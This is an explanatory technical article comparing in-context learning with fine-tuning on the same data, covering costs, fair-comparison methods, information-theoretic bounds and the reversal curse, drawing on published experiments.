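# When in-context learning beats weight updates on the same data

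## Two ways a trained model can learn from the same data

A neural network that has finished its main training can still learn from new data through fine-tuning or in-context learning. Fine-tuning changes the network by training it further on the data. In-context learning leaves the network unchanged and puts the data in its input, before the question. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. The comparison fits well enough, but in-context learning can involve more than looking things up. A model can often infer a rule from a handful of worked examples and apply it to a new case.

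People who build on language models often choose between in-context learning and weight updates, mostly based on cost and convenience. The choice also bears on a dispute in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Some alignment researchers have argued that a learner inside a trained network could gain abilities faster than the training that produced it.

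### Weights and gradient steps

A neural network is a long calculation, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in it. Whatever the network learns in training is stored in the values of those weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 175 billion weights.

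Training needs a score for how badly the model predicts, and that score is the loss. For a text of $n$ tokens $s_1,\dots,s_n$ the usual loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_\theta(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $P_\theta$ for the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. At one half it adds 0.69, and at one in a hundred it adds 4.6.

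To lower the loss, a training program computes the gradient: one number for each weight, equal to how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step then moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The factor $\eta$ is the learning rate, and it is usually tiny. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues mostly used 0.0003 when they fine-tuned Google's model Gemini 1.5 Flash for *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). At that rate, the plain formula lowers a weight with a gradient of 2 by 0.0006. A weight update is any change like this that a program computes from data and writes into the weights.

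Pretraining starts from random weights and repeats the training step an enormous number of times on general text. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and repeats the step on a smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes the pretrained weights and trains only small added matrices. For GPT-3, this reduced the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

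### Context and attention

The context is everything a model reads before it answers, including instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or examples provided. GPT-3 had room for 2,048 tokens. By 2025, models could take between 100,000 and a million, according to *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025).

Most language models are transformers, a design that comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer draws on its context through attention, which works much like a lookup. In each of its layers the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The key serves as an address and the value as the content at that address, in the terms of *Attention as Binding* (2025). The model compares the current token's query with the key of each token up to and including the current one, turns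 the matches into shares that add up to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. For the token at position $i$ this gives

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{t \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values and $d$ is the length of the key. A close match between query and key makes $a_{ij}$ large, so most of the output comes from the places in the context that fit the current token best.

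The matrices that turn tokens into queries, keys and values are part of the weights and don't change while the model runs. The model computes new keys and values for each context and stores them in the key-value cache while it writes its answer, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

In-context learning is improvement at a task from information in the context, without any change to the weights. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 for it by putting worked examples in the context, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unfinished one for the model to complete. On the simple task of removing stray symbols from a word, performance rose with the number of examples, without any gradient steps. The paper uses the term whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its pretraining, and deliberately leaves open which of these happens.

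Context can affect a model much like a weight update does, even though the weights stay fixed. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a transformer block, which is an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer that processes each token separately. Removing the context and making a particular low-rank change to the feed-forward weights leaves the block's output the same. This weight change only describes the context's effect mathematically. The stored weights do not change, so the effect disappears when the context is removed.

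### One sentence by both routes

Lampinen and colleagues use the example sentence "B's mother is A", where the letters stand for names that have not appeared together in the model's training so far.

Fine-tuning trains the model to predict the words of the sentence "B's mother is A". Given "B's mother is", the model at first assigns the name A a probability of perhaps one in ten thousand, so the loss on that token is about 9.2. The training program computes the gradient layer by layer and adjusts the weights, which makes A a little more likely after those words. After enough repetitions, the model completes the sentence almost every time. The sentence is then stored as a very large number of very small changes to the weights, not as a line of text that someone could find in the file.

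Whether those changes help with a different question depends on how much the two have in common inside the network. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out a formula, from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland, for what one small gradient step on an input $x$ with the answer $y$ does to the prediction on another input $x'$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(x') \approx -\eta\; A(x')\; K(x', x)\; G(x, y)$$

Here $\pi(x')$ is the model's probabilities for the next token after $x'$. $G$ measures the error on the training example, and $A$ converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. $K$ compares the gradients of the scores on the two inputs, and it is large when both depend on the same weights in similar ways. The prompt "The mother of B is" may well overlap a lot with the trained sentence in the weights it depends on. The question "Who is A's son?" has a different cue and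 a different name as its answer. If its overlap with the trained sentence is small, the training step barely changes the model's answer. This is one way to picture why fine-tuned models often fail to reverse a fact.

The other way is to put the sentence in the context before the question: "B's mother is A. Who is A's son?" The model computes a key and a value for each token of the sentence in every layer. When it processes the A in the question, the query at that token can match the key of the earlier A. The earlier A came after B, so its value in the higher layers can contain information about B, which attention carries to the position where the answer starts. *Attention as Binding* suggests reading keys as roles, such as parent or child, and values as whatever fills them. This is a tidy interpretation of the mechanism, but it conveys why the model can answer questions about a fact in its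 context starting from either name, since both names are present when it processes the question.

### Where the fact sits, for how long, and at what cost

After fine-tuning, the fact lasts until someone changes the weights again, and the weight file stays the same size. Chlon and Huang (2026) point out in *When Thoughts Become Memory* that full fine-tuning therefore writes into the same bits that already hold the pretrained model. If a model has $P$ weights of $b$ bits each, and the new data are independent of the pretraining data, then the information the weights hold about the new data plus the information they hold about the old data cannot exceed $bP$ bits. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, the limit is 128 billion bits. One sentence about B will not come close to that limit, but a large enough dataset could reach it.

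Context, in contrast, takes up more memory as it grows, because the cache holds a state for every token at every layer (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, *Cartridges++*, 2026). *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) reports a cache size of about 141 mebibytes per 1,000 tokens for models with 4 or 8 billion weights, so "B's mother is A", at roughly six tokens, takes a little under one mebibyte. A Llama model with 70 billion weights needs 84 gigabytes of memory to answer one question over 128,000 tokens, according to Eyuboglu and colleagues.

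The cache, which is the model's processed form of the text, is also short-lived, though the text itself can be kept in a file indefinitely. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the cache as short-term memory, discarded once the model has finished, and the feed-forward layers as long-term memory, which gradient descent fills during training. Companies that sell access to models do keep some caches for reuse. Anthropic's documentation, *Prompt caching*, gives a lifetime of five minutes after the last use, or an hour for a higher price, and a minimum length of 512 tokens on the newest models. The sentence about B is far too short to qualify, so unless it were part of a longer text, the model would have to process it again with every question.

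How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives a common rule of thumb that a model needs about two arithmetic operations per weight to read a token and about six to train on it. With 8 billion weights, reading the six-token sentence takes roughly 100 billion operations, and one gradient step on it takes roughly 300 billion. A hundred steps therefore take as much computation as 300 readings, all before the model answers its first question. After that, using the fact adds no computation, because the changed weights need exactly as many operations as the old ones. Low-rank adaptation can also avoid extra computation after training, because engineers can add the small matrices into the main weights once training ends, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes.

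A fact in the context takes compute every time the model answers a question. The model either rereads the text or works from a stored cache, and even with a cache it must look over all the stored keys for each new token of the answer, which takes longer as the context grows. Anthropic charges between 2.5 and 10 percent of the normal input price for cached text. Using the context is plainly cheaper than updating the weights for one sentence and a few questions, but it can be more expensive for a thick manual and a million questions.

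### Sample efficiency and generalization

Cost says little about how well a model has learned, and "learns better" can mean two different things. Sample efficiency is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Generalization is how well the learner does on cases that it did not see, including cases that differ in kind from the examples. Imagine two learners that practise adding three-digit numbers, with these made-up scores:

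| Learner | Examples needed to get 90% of new three-digit sums right | Five-digit sums right after that |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 20% |
| Q | 1,000 | 85% |

P is a hundred times as sample-efficient as Q, but Q generalizes much further. P may have learned a shortcut that works only for short numbers, while Q took longer to learn the method of carrying digits but then retained it. Someone who tested only three-digit sums would conclude that P is simply the better learner.

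### Outer training and the inner learner

Brown and colleagues describe pretraining a language model as two nested loops. In the outer loop, gradient steps adjust the weights over a vast number of texts. In the inner loop, the model uses the earlier part of a single text to predict the later part. For example, if the first ten lines of a glossary each pair an English word with its French equivalent, a model that learns this pattern from them will predict the eleventh line better. The outer loop favours weights that make this possible, so no engineer has to write the procedure by hand.

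Outer training, mainly pretraining, sets the model's weights. The inner learner is the procedure by which the trained network learns from its context while the weights stay fixed. It may differ from outer training in how fast it learns, how it updates and which generalizations it tends to draw from the same examples. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) makes this point with reference to "mesa-optimization", Hubinger and colleagues' term for an optimizer that arises inside a trained model.

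In-context learning builds on what the model learned in pretraining. When a model answers a question about B after reading one sentence, that sentence supplied only the last fact it needed. Pretraining had already put the rest into the weights, including what a mother is, that a woman's son has her as his mother, and how questions work in English.

Fine-tuning, however, starts from the same weights as in-context learning, so it also has a model that already handles English and family relations and only has to add the one fact. When the same pretrained model learns the same data both ways, any difference in the outcome must therefore come from what each method does with the new data and the model's existing knowledge, not from a difference in pretraining. Comparing in-context learning with pretraining from scratch would instead compare a learner that has prior knowledge with one that starts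 from random weights and has to learn everything.

That leaves two questions. When does putting data in a model's context work better than updating its weights on the same data? In those cases, does the better result show that an inner learner can outpace the training that produced it?

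## How to compare the two fairly

In a data-matched comparison, in-context learning and fine-tuning start from the same base model and use the same new data. Two such comparisons can still get opposite results, because experimenters also choose how long to fine-tune, how to arrange the examples in the context, what to score and how much computation to allow. Published comparisons do disagree, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to experiments that put one method at a disadvantage. They call for a precisely defined task, equal resources and a metric that means the same thing for both methods.

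### What has to be equal

If a large model reads the examples in its context while a small one trains on them, any difference in results could come from the model rather than the method. Even when both methods use the same base model, the comparison can mislead if the model's pretraining data included the test questions. Ghosh and colleagues suspect this happened with Qwen-2.5-7B, a 2024 model that did far better than the others they tried on a public dataset from 2018. They used artificial languages in their main experiments partly to rule out this problem.

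Tuning effort is harder to match because the two methods have almost no settings in common. Fine-tuning requires choosing a learning rate, a batch size and a number of epochs (passes through the training data), while in-context learning requires choosing how many examples to include, how to order and word them, and how often to repeat them. Ghosh and colleagues therefore compare fine-tuning at its best epoch out of 50 with in-context learning at its best number of repetitions out of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. They found that one earlier study favouring in-context learning had fine-tuned for a single epoch, and another for two to five.

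Chlon and Huang tested GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million weights, on four passages of 512 tokens. They either put a passage in the model's context or trained the model on it, then had the model continue the passage from an eight-token cue. The scores are the bits the model needed per token, so lower is better.

| How GPT-2 got the passage | Bits per token, range over four passages |
|---|---|
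| In context | 0.62–1.92 |
| Fine-tuning, 1 epoch | 5.44–6.64 |
| Fine-tuning, 4 epochs | 2.91–4.46 |
| Fine-tuning, 16 epochs | 0.23–0.36 |

With the same model and passages, in-context learning would clearly beat four epochs of fine-tuning but lose to sixteen.

Choosing settings such as the learning rate also takes data. Researchers often use a large held-out set, which a person with only 20 labelled examples doesn't have. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) avoids the extra set by having the model predict each example before training on it. Each prediction counts towards the score for that combination of settings. The paper tries 15 combinations of learning rate and epochs this way.

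Compute can't be matched in any single way, because fine-tuning costs once and context costs something at every query. The rule of thumb of six operations per weight to train on a token and two to read one gives a rough break-even point. With $N$ weights, $T$ tokens of examples, $E$ epochs and $q$ queries, the costs are equal when

$$6NTE = 2NTq, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = 3E$$

At 40 epochs, the break-even point is 120 queries. Below that, in-context learning uses less compute even if the model processes all the examples again for each query, and caching them raises the break-even point considerably. This estimate leaves out the compute used by attention. Ghosh and colleagues match only the data and report compute separately, which seems sensible when the number of queries is unknown.

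### What happened when model size was equal

Around 2022, several researchers concluded that in-context learning generalizes better than fine-tuning to out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source than the training data or is built by different rules. But the models they compared differed greatly in size. Si and colleagues, for example, compared GPT-3 to a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which has 350 million weights, one five-hundredth as many as GPT-3. They also trained RoBERTa-large on the full dataset, while GPT-3 got a few examples.

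In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison using the same models for both methods. The models were seven sizes of OPT, a family of language models from Meta, from 125 million to 30 billion weights, all pretrained on the same data. In the main experiments, each method got 16 labelled examples, and they repeated every run with ten different random draws. Fine-tuning ran for 40 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001. More examples might not have fit in the context window, since 32 examples from one of the datasets exceeded OPT's limit of 2,048 tokens.

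The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using examples from two standard datasets, MNLI and RTE. An answer counted as correct if the model gave the right word, "Yes" or "No", a higher probability than the wrong one. For the out-of-distribution test, the team used part of HANS, a dataset built to detect models that rely on shared words. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" has almost the same words as "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" but doesn't follow from it. Always giving the same answer scores 50 percent on HANS.

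The 30-billion-weight model averaged 61.7 percent on RTE and 60.5 percent on HANS with 16 RTE examples in context. On HANS, it beat a fine-tuned model with 350 million weights by 9 percentage points. Its lead over a fine-tuned model of its own size was only 2 points, which was not statistically significant, and a fine-tuned model with 6.7 billion weights beat it by 2 points. So most of the apparent advantage of in-context learning came from the difference in model size.

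The result also depended on which checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) the team used. The table shows the fine-tuned model's lead on HANS, in percentage points, over in-context learning in a model of the same size.

| Model size | RTE examples, checkpoint picked on RTE | RTE examples, picked on HANS | MNLI examples, picked on MNLI | MNLI examples, picked on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
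| 6.7 billion | +12 | +15 | +9 | +12 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +14 | +8 | +11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | +6 | 0 | +10 |

At 30 billion weights, fine-tuning wins only if the experimenter picks the checkpoint on HANS itself. Mosbach and colleagues showed that 50 HANS examples are enough to tell good checkpoints from bad ones. But those 50 are labelled data too, about three times as many as the 16 training examples, and they come from the distribution that was supposed to be new. The results with checkpoints picked on the original dataset are fairer, and they support the claim that the two methods generalize about equally well at the largest size and that fine-tuning does better at 6.7 and 13 billion.

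Other results were mixed. On new pairs from MNLI itself, in-context learning beat fine-tuning by 1 point at 6.7 billion weights, 3 at 13 billion and 6 at 30 billion. A second task, spotting paraphrases, was of little use for comparing the methods, because only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than giving the same answer every time. Results for Pythia, another model family, were much like OPT's on RTE and HANS, with fine-tuning between 0 and 8 points ahead at equal size.

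These models were also poor in-context learners. With MNLI examples, most of them stayed close to chance (50 percent) on HANS, so much of fine-tuning's lead reflects how poorly in-context learning worked in these models. The study is strong evidence against the earlier comparisons, but much weaker evidence about models that learn well from context.

Ghosh and colleagues later criticized its metric. A fine-tuned model has different weights and is given only the question, while in-context learning puts a long string of examples before it. Both differences can shift the probability of an answer for reasons unrelated to learning. Ghosh and colleagues propose testing whether a model gives correct strings a lower loss than slightly wrong ones in the same format, so that any shift common to both cancels out.

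The criticism applies more to raw loss than to the accuracy score Mosbach and colleagues used, which already compares two answers to the same question. Examples in context can still bias a model towards "Yes" on every question, and the team did not correct for that. However, when Ghosh and colleagues ran MNLI with their own metric, fine-tuning again did better, on both familiar and new genres of text. In their artificial languages the two methods tied out of distribution, so the choice of task may matter more here than the choice of metric.

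### Adding up the whole learning curve

All these scores describe a learner after a fixed number of examples. Prequential code length covers the whole course of learning. The learner predicts the first item, learns from it, predicts the second, and so on, and the score is the total number of bits it needed. An item that the learner gave a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one it gave a probability of one eighth costs 3. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, define it as a sum over the items:

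$$\text{code length} = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{1}{p_{k-1}(d_k)}$$

where $d_1,\dots,d_N$ are the items in order and $p_{k-1}(d_k)$ is the probability that the learner gives item $k$ after learning from the $k-1$ items before it. In fine-tuning, what it has learned so far sits in the changed weights. In in-context learning, it sits in the model's internal state after reading those items. If a plot shows the bits for each new item against the number of items already seen, the code length is the area under the curve.

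Suppose learner A needs 3 bits for the first item, 2 for the second and 1 for each item after that. Learner B needs 4, 3 and 2 bits for the first three items and 0.5 for each item after that. From the fifth item on, the total after $n$ items is $8+(n-5)$ bits for A and $10+0.5(n-5)$ bits for B.

| Items so far | A's total bits | B's total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 9 | 12 | 12 |
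| 13 | 16 | 14 |

A has the shorter code up to the eighth item, the two tie at nine, and B is ahead from then on. B predicts each new item better from the fourth onward, but its bad start keeps its total higher through the eighth. Total bits are the right score for a learner whose predictions count from the first item. If the model will be used only after it has seen five examples, B is the better choice, despite its longer code. Bornschein and colleagues warn that the prequential score mixes in early performance in this way. They use it to choose settings and report final results on separate test data.

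The individual terms avoid the problem. Chlon and Huang prove that if the order of the items carries no information, each term equals, on average, the learner's loss on unseen data after that many items. A single run can therefore trace the learning curve, but it is noisy, so averaging over several orders is better. They checked this with GPT-2 on short passages of Shakespeare, fine-tuning on each passage once as it arrived. The totals matched separately measured learning curves to within 0.1 percent for in-context learning and 1.5 percent for fine-tuning. In context, GPT-2 stopped improving after about eight passages, at 6.8 to 6.9 bits per token, and its context window held only 14 passages. Fine-tuning kept improving and reached 5.49 bits per token after 256 passages.

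### What the saved bits consist of

Two learners can save the same number of bits for different reasons, and Chlon and Huang derive a formula that separates them. Let $Q$ be the answer to a held-out query and $D$ the new data. Let $Z$ be the memory that the model makes from $D$, which is the key-value cache in one case and the changed weights in the other. The base model gives the answer probability $p_0(Q)$, and after learning the probability is $p(Q\mid Z)$. The number of bits saved is the logarithm of their ratio. Writing $P^*$ for the true probabilities, which nobody needs to know for this step,

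$$\log_2\frac{p(Q\mid Z)}{p_0(Q)} = \log_2\frac{P^*(Q\mid Z)}{P^*(Q)} + \log_2\frac{P^*(Q)}{p_0(Q)} - \log_2\frac{P^*(Q\mid Z)}{p(Q\mid Z)}$$

This is plain algebra, since every $P^*$ on the right cancels. Averaging over the true distribution turns each piece into a standard quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{bits saved}] = \underbrace{I(Q;Z)}_{\text{stored}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(P^*_Q\,\|\,p_0)}_{\text{prior correction}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P^*_{Q\mid Z}\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid Z)\big)}_{\text{decoding loss}}$$

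The mutual information $I(Q;Z)$ is the amount of information the memory contains about the answer. $\mathrm{KL}$ is the average extra loss, in bits, from forecasting with the wrong probabilities, and it is never negative. The prior correction is the part of the base model's loss that came from assigning wrong probabilities to answers in general. The decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best one possible from its memory. The formula holds for any model whose memory comes only from the data and from randomness unrelated to the query.

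If the answer to a yes-or-no query is "yes" half the time, and a base model always gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the model needs 1.32 bits on average. A well-calibrated guesser would need 1, so the prior correction is 0.32 bits. If the new data contain the answer, and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 after learning, the memory stores 1 bit, the decoding loss is 0.15 bits, and the saving is $1 + 0.32 - 0.15 = 1.17$ bits. If the data showed only that "yes" and "no" are equally common, the model could still save up to 0.32 bits. Chlon and Huang use this saving to explain why worked examples with random labels can help a model.

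When both methods start from the same base model, the prior correction is the same for both and drops out of the comparison:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{context's lead}] = \big(I(Q;Z_{\text{context}}) - I(Q;Z_{\text{weights}})\big) + \big(\text{loss}_{\text{weights}} - \text{loss}_{\text{context}}\big)$$

where "loss" is the decoding loss. Context can win by holding more information about the query or by making better use of what it holds.

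### When one measurement is enough

Decoding loss can't be negative, so a method can save at most the information it stores plus the prior correction. Fine-tuning can store only as many bits as the trained weights can hold, and in-context learning can store only the information in the part of the data that fits in the context window. If one method's measured saving exceeds the most the other could save, the first method is better and there is no need to run the second.

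Chlon and Huang tested this on a three-layer transformer with 104,194 weights, which they had trained to solve small regression problems from examples in its context. They could calculate the information terms exactly in this setting. One alternative to context was an adapter, a small set of added trainable numbers, that could store only 4 bits. A prior correction of 0.37 bits raised the most it could save to 4.37 bits. A context of 16 examples saved 6.8 to 7.3 bits, so the adapter could never match it, however much data it trained on.

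When all the examples fitted in the window, context beat full fine-tuning of the same transformer by 2.7 to 7.0 bits, and every training schedule tested made the model worse. This setup favours context, because the model had been trained only for in-context learning. With more data, fine-tuning won, first at 128 examples against a window of 8 and at 256 against a window of 16. Context stopped improving once the window was full, while fine-tuning on 1,024 examples saved 10.7 of a possible 11.5 bits. The ceilings determined the winner in advance in 25 of 64 comparisons, and all 25 agreed with the measured winner. On three pretrained networks outside language, including the table model TabPFN, they determined the winner in 36 of 96 comparisons, and all 86 checks against measured winners agreed.

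Chlon and Huang offer a statistical test for cases where the information terms can't be calculated. It needs only the two models' probabilities on held-out queries. To check whether context wins, the test starts with a stake of 1 and bets part of it on context before each query. The stake grows when context needs fewer bits than the fine-tuned model and shrinks when it needs more. If context is no better, the stake has at most a 1-in-40 chance of reaching 40, however long the test runs. A second stake, bet on fine-tuning, checks for the opposite result, and the total risk of a wrong verdict is at most 5 percent. In 64,000 runs with GPT-2, the test picked the better method 61,948 times, picked the worse one 4 times, and reached no verdict in the rest.

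The result applies only to the two models tested, on that task, so it can't show whether someone stopped training too early. For the 512-token passages in GPT-2's context, the test correctly favoured context over four epochs of fine-tuning, but also correctly favoured sixteen epochs over context.

The ceilings are much harder to use on large models. Calculating them requires knowing the true distribution of queries and data, which researchers know for regression problems they designed but not for ordinary text. The calculation also requires the examples and the query to be drawn independently from one task, which is rarely true of documents or conversations.

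Storage limits rarely show which method wins, either. They can prove that in-context learning wins only if the trained weights can hold fewer bits than the useful information in the context window. Full fine-tuning of a large model can store billions of bits, and even the tiny transformer had enough capacity that the limit didn't rule out full fine-tuning at any data size. Storage limits can prove that fine-tuning wins only if there is more data than the window holds, and a window of a million tokens holds most small datasets.

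If all the data fit in the context window, the cache keeps all the information in them. Ordinary high-precision fine-tuning generally produces different weights for different datasets, so in principle the weights keep the information too. Chlon and Huang conclude that in this case the difference between the two methods is almost entirely decoding loss, which is the failure to use stored information. For example, a model trained on "B's mother is A" until it completes the sentence every time clearly has the fact in its weights, so if it still can't name A's son, it has failed to use what it stored.

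## Drawing new conclusions from stated facts

Fine-tuned models can often reproduce a fact they were trained on in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* and measured it with made-up celebrities. They had GPT-4 invent facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and trained GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each. One set of 30 facts always put the name first, and another always put the description first. A third set gave its facts in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed. The scores are for the largest GPT-3 model, tested on new wordings.

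| Order in the training data | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

After training on sentences that put the name before the description, the model gave the right name no more probability than a random celebrity's name when prompted with the description. This held for all four sizes of GPT-3 tested. A larger dataset of 40,000 documents didn't help the smallest model, and no combination of learning rate and batch size helped either.

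With the sentence in its context, GPT-3 scored 100 percent in seven of eight tests and 97 percent in the other. These tests were easy, though, because the context held only the relevant fact and three worked examples, which left few names to choose from.

The same pattern appears in facts learned during pretraining. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data.

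### What the training loss leaves out

For a sentence that gives a name $n$ and then a description $d$, the loss has two parts:

$$-\log P_\theta(n,d) = -\log P_\theta(n) - \log P_\theta(d\mid n)$$

Training raises the probability of the name at the start of a text and of the description after the name. The reverse question depends on $P_\theta(n\mid d)$, which does not appear in the sum.

In probability theory, Bayes' rule connects the two directions. Suppose that 30 celebrities are equally likely to come up. The description has a probability of 0.9 after Barrington's name, and its probabilities after the other 29 names add up to 0.1. Then anyone who reads the description should expect Barrington with probability

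$$P(n\mid d) = \frac{0.9}{0.9+0.1} = 0.9$$

A language model doesn't work out the reverse answer this way. As with "B's mother is A", a gradient step on the forward sentence barely changes the reverse answer unless both depend on the same weights. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the step adds information about the description to the model's internal representation of the name. The loss doesn't reward adding information about the name to the representation of the description. When the sentence is in the context, the model can use attention to find the description from the name or the name from the description.

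If this explanation is right, the failure should disappear once training makes the model predict the name from the description. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* by blanking out words in the training sentences. They used BERT-Large, an older model built to fill in blanks, and Gemma-3 4B, a Google model that predicts the next token. Gemma saw each sentence with a blank in it, then the full sentence. On the simplest dataset, they trained small models from scratch. All the models also trained on many other facts in both directions.

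| Dataset | Next-token prediction | BERT-style blanks | Next-token prediction after a copy with blanks | Either kind of blanks, but never the item to be recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reversals | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column is the strongest evidence for the explanation. Training on filling in blanks helps only if the blanks sometimes cover the item that the reverse question asks for. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports a similar contrast between two pretrained models. GLM, which learned by filling in blanks, answered about 80 percent of reversed questions, and Llama answered none.

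Missing logic is a less likely cause of reversal failures. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small GPT-style models from scratch on invented family trees. After reading "A is the father of B" in training, the best models correctly named A's son more than 95 percent of the time, so they had learned how "father" and "son" relate. They did much worse when a question started from B, the name that came second in the training sentence. Diffusion language models, which don't generate text from left to right, showed no such drop.

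### Gemini on invented facts

Lampinen and colleagues made the in-context test harder than Berglund and colleagues had by putting a whole training set into the context of Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the model had to find the relevant fact among many others. They also fine-tuned the same model on the same documents for 200 to 1,000 steps. All the facts were invented, and before fine-tuning the model scored close to chance on the tests where the team checked for leaks from pretraining. In the four tests about facts, the team counted the model as correct if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong alternatives, which the question didn't list.

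| Test | Example of a required inference | Score from guessing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities | From a description to the name | 25% | Context near 100%, fine-tuning near 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | "femp are more dangerous than glon", so glon are less dangerous than femp | 50% | Context ahead by a smaller margin |
| Syllogisms | All glon are yomp and all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp | 17% | Context far ahead, fine-tuning above chance |
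| Hierarchy of 110 categories | Gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, so gruds are rony | 25% | Context moderately ahead, except on categories with almost no stated facts |
| Invented procedure | Applying known rules in a new combination | – | Context ahead when there are few examples |

The celebrity result reproduces the reversal curse in a newer model, using Berglund and colleagues' data. The fine-tuned model scored nearly zero, worse than guessing, because it always preferred names that it had learned to produce as answers, whatever the description. Its score therefore reflects this bias as well as a failure to reverse the fact. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) later removed much of the bias in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* by also training Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce random names from the list, so that every name had served as an answer. Their fine-tuned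 model still failed on reversals, even with 16 attempts per question.

Too little training is an unlikely explanation. A thousand steps of 16 examples each is only about four passes through the 3,600 celebrity sentences, but each fact appears in 30 wordings, so the model would be trained on it more than a hundred times. Berglund and colleagues also trained Llama models for 20 epochs on instructions of the form "Answer with X when you see Y", where X is the answer and Y is the question. Accuracy on the questions stayed below 7 percent, compared with more than 80 percent when the instruction put the question first.

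The syllogisms distinguish logical inference from word association. Fine-tuning on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" can make "All X include Z" more likely just because the words now go together. Fine-tuning beat chance, possibly because this shortcut gives the right answer for some syllogisms, but in-context learning did much better. The shortcut gives wrong answers when "all" becomes "some", and most forms of syllogism require more than word association.

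The hierarchy test is the closest to ordinary reading. Lampinen and colleagues took real categories of animals and objects, with their properties, and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with a nonsense word. They then wrote 2,200 short encyclopedia-style articles. The wrong answer options were true of something else in the hierarchy, so a model couldn't find the right answer just by recognizing a familiar phrase. In-context learning did somewhat better than weight updates even on simple rewordings of stated facts, and its lead was larger on reversals and syllogisms.

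For the last test, the team invented "derivatoids", a procedure that looks like taking a derivative but follows different rules. For example, $64^x$ becomes $x^{64}$, and "sin" becomes "meep". The model saw examples with some combinations of functions and had to transform others. In-context learning did better with few examples but hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning improved steadily. Surprisingly, new combinations were about as easy as familiar ones, so this test shows more about sample efficiency than about generalization.

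### Where the lead shrinks

Fine-tuning did reverse some facts in the hierarchy. If the training articles say that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the model can use the wings to infer that eagles are birds. Chaudhry and colleagues later distinguished reversals with such an indirect route from strict reversals, which have none. When they required the model to list all the right answers, fine-tuning alone did poorly on both kinds. The reversal curse therefore applies most clearly to isolated facts. Real documents usually contain related facts, so tests that use isolated facts about celebrities probably overstate how often the problem occurs in practice.

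Both methods struggled with held-out categories, for which the articles gave only the parent category and the models had to infer the rest. This part of the comparison also wasn't strictly data-matched. Gemini did worse as its context grew, so for the largest datasets the team gave it a random eighth of the documents, while fine-tuning used all of them. Many facts occurred in several articles, but a category's one stated fact may sometimes have been missing from the context. The smaller sample could also have helped, because it left less irrelevant text to search.

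Accuracy in context also fell considerably when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. They suspect that models search a long context less effectively when they have not already learned what its words mean. If so, tests built on nonsense words understate how well context works on ordinary text.

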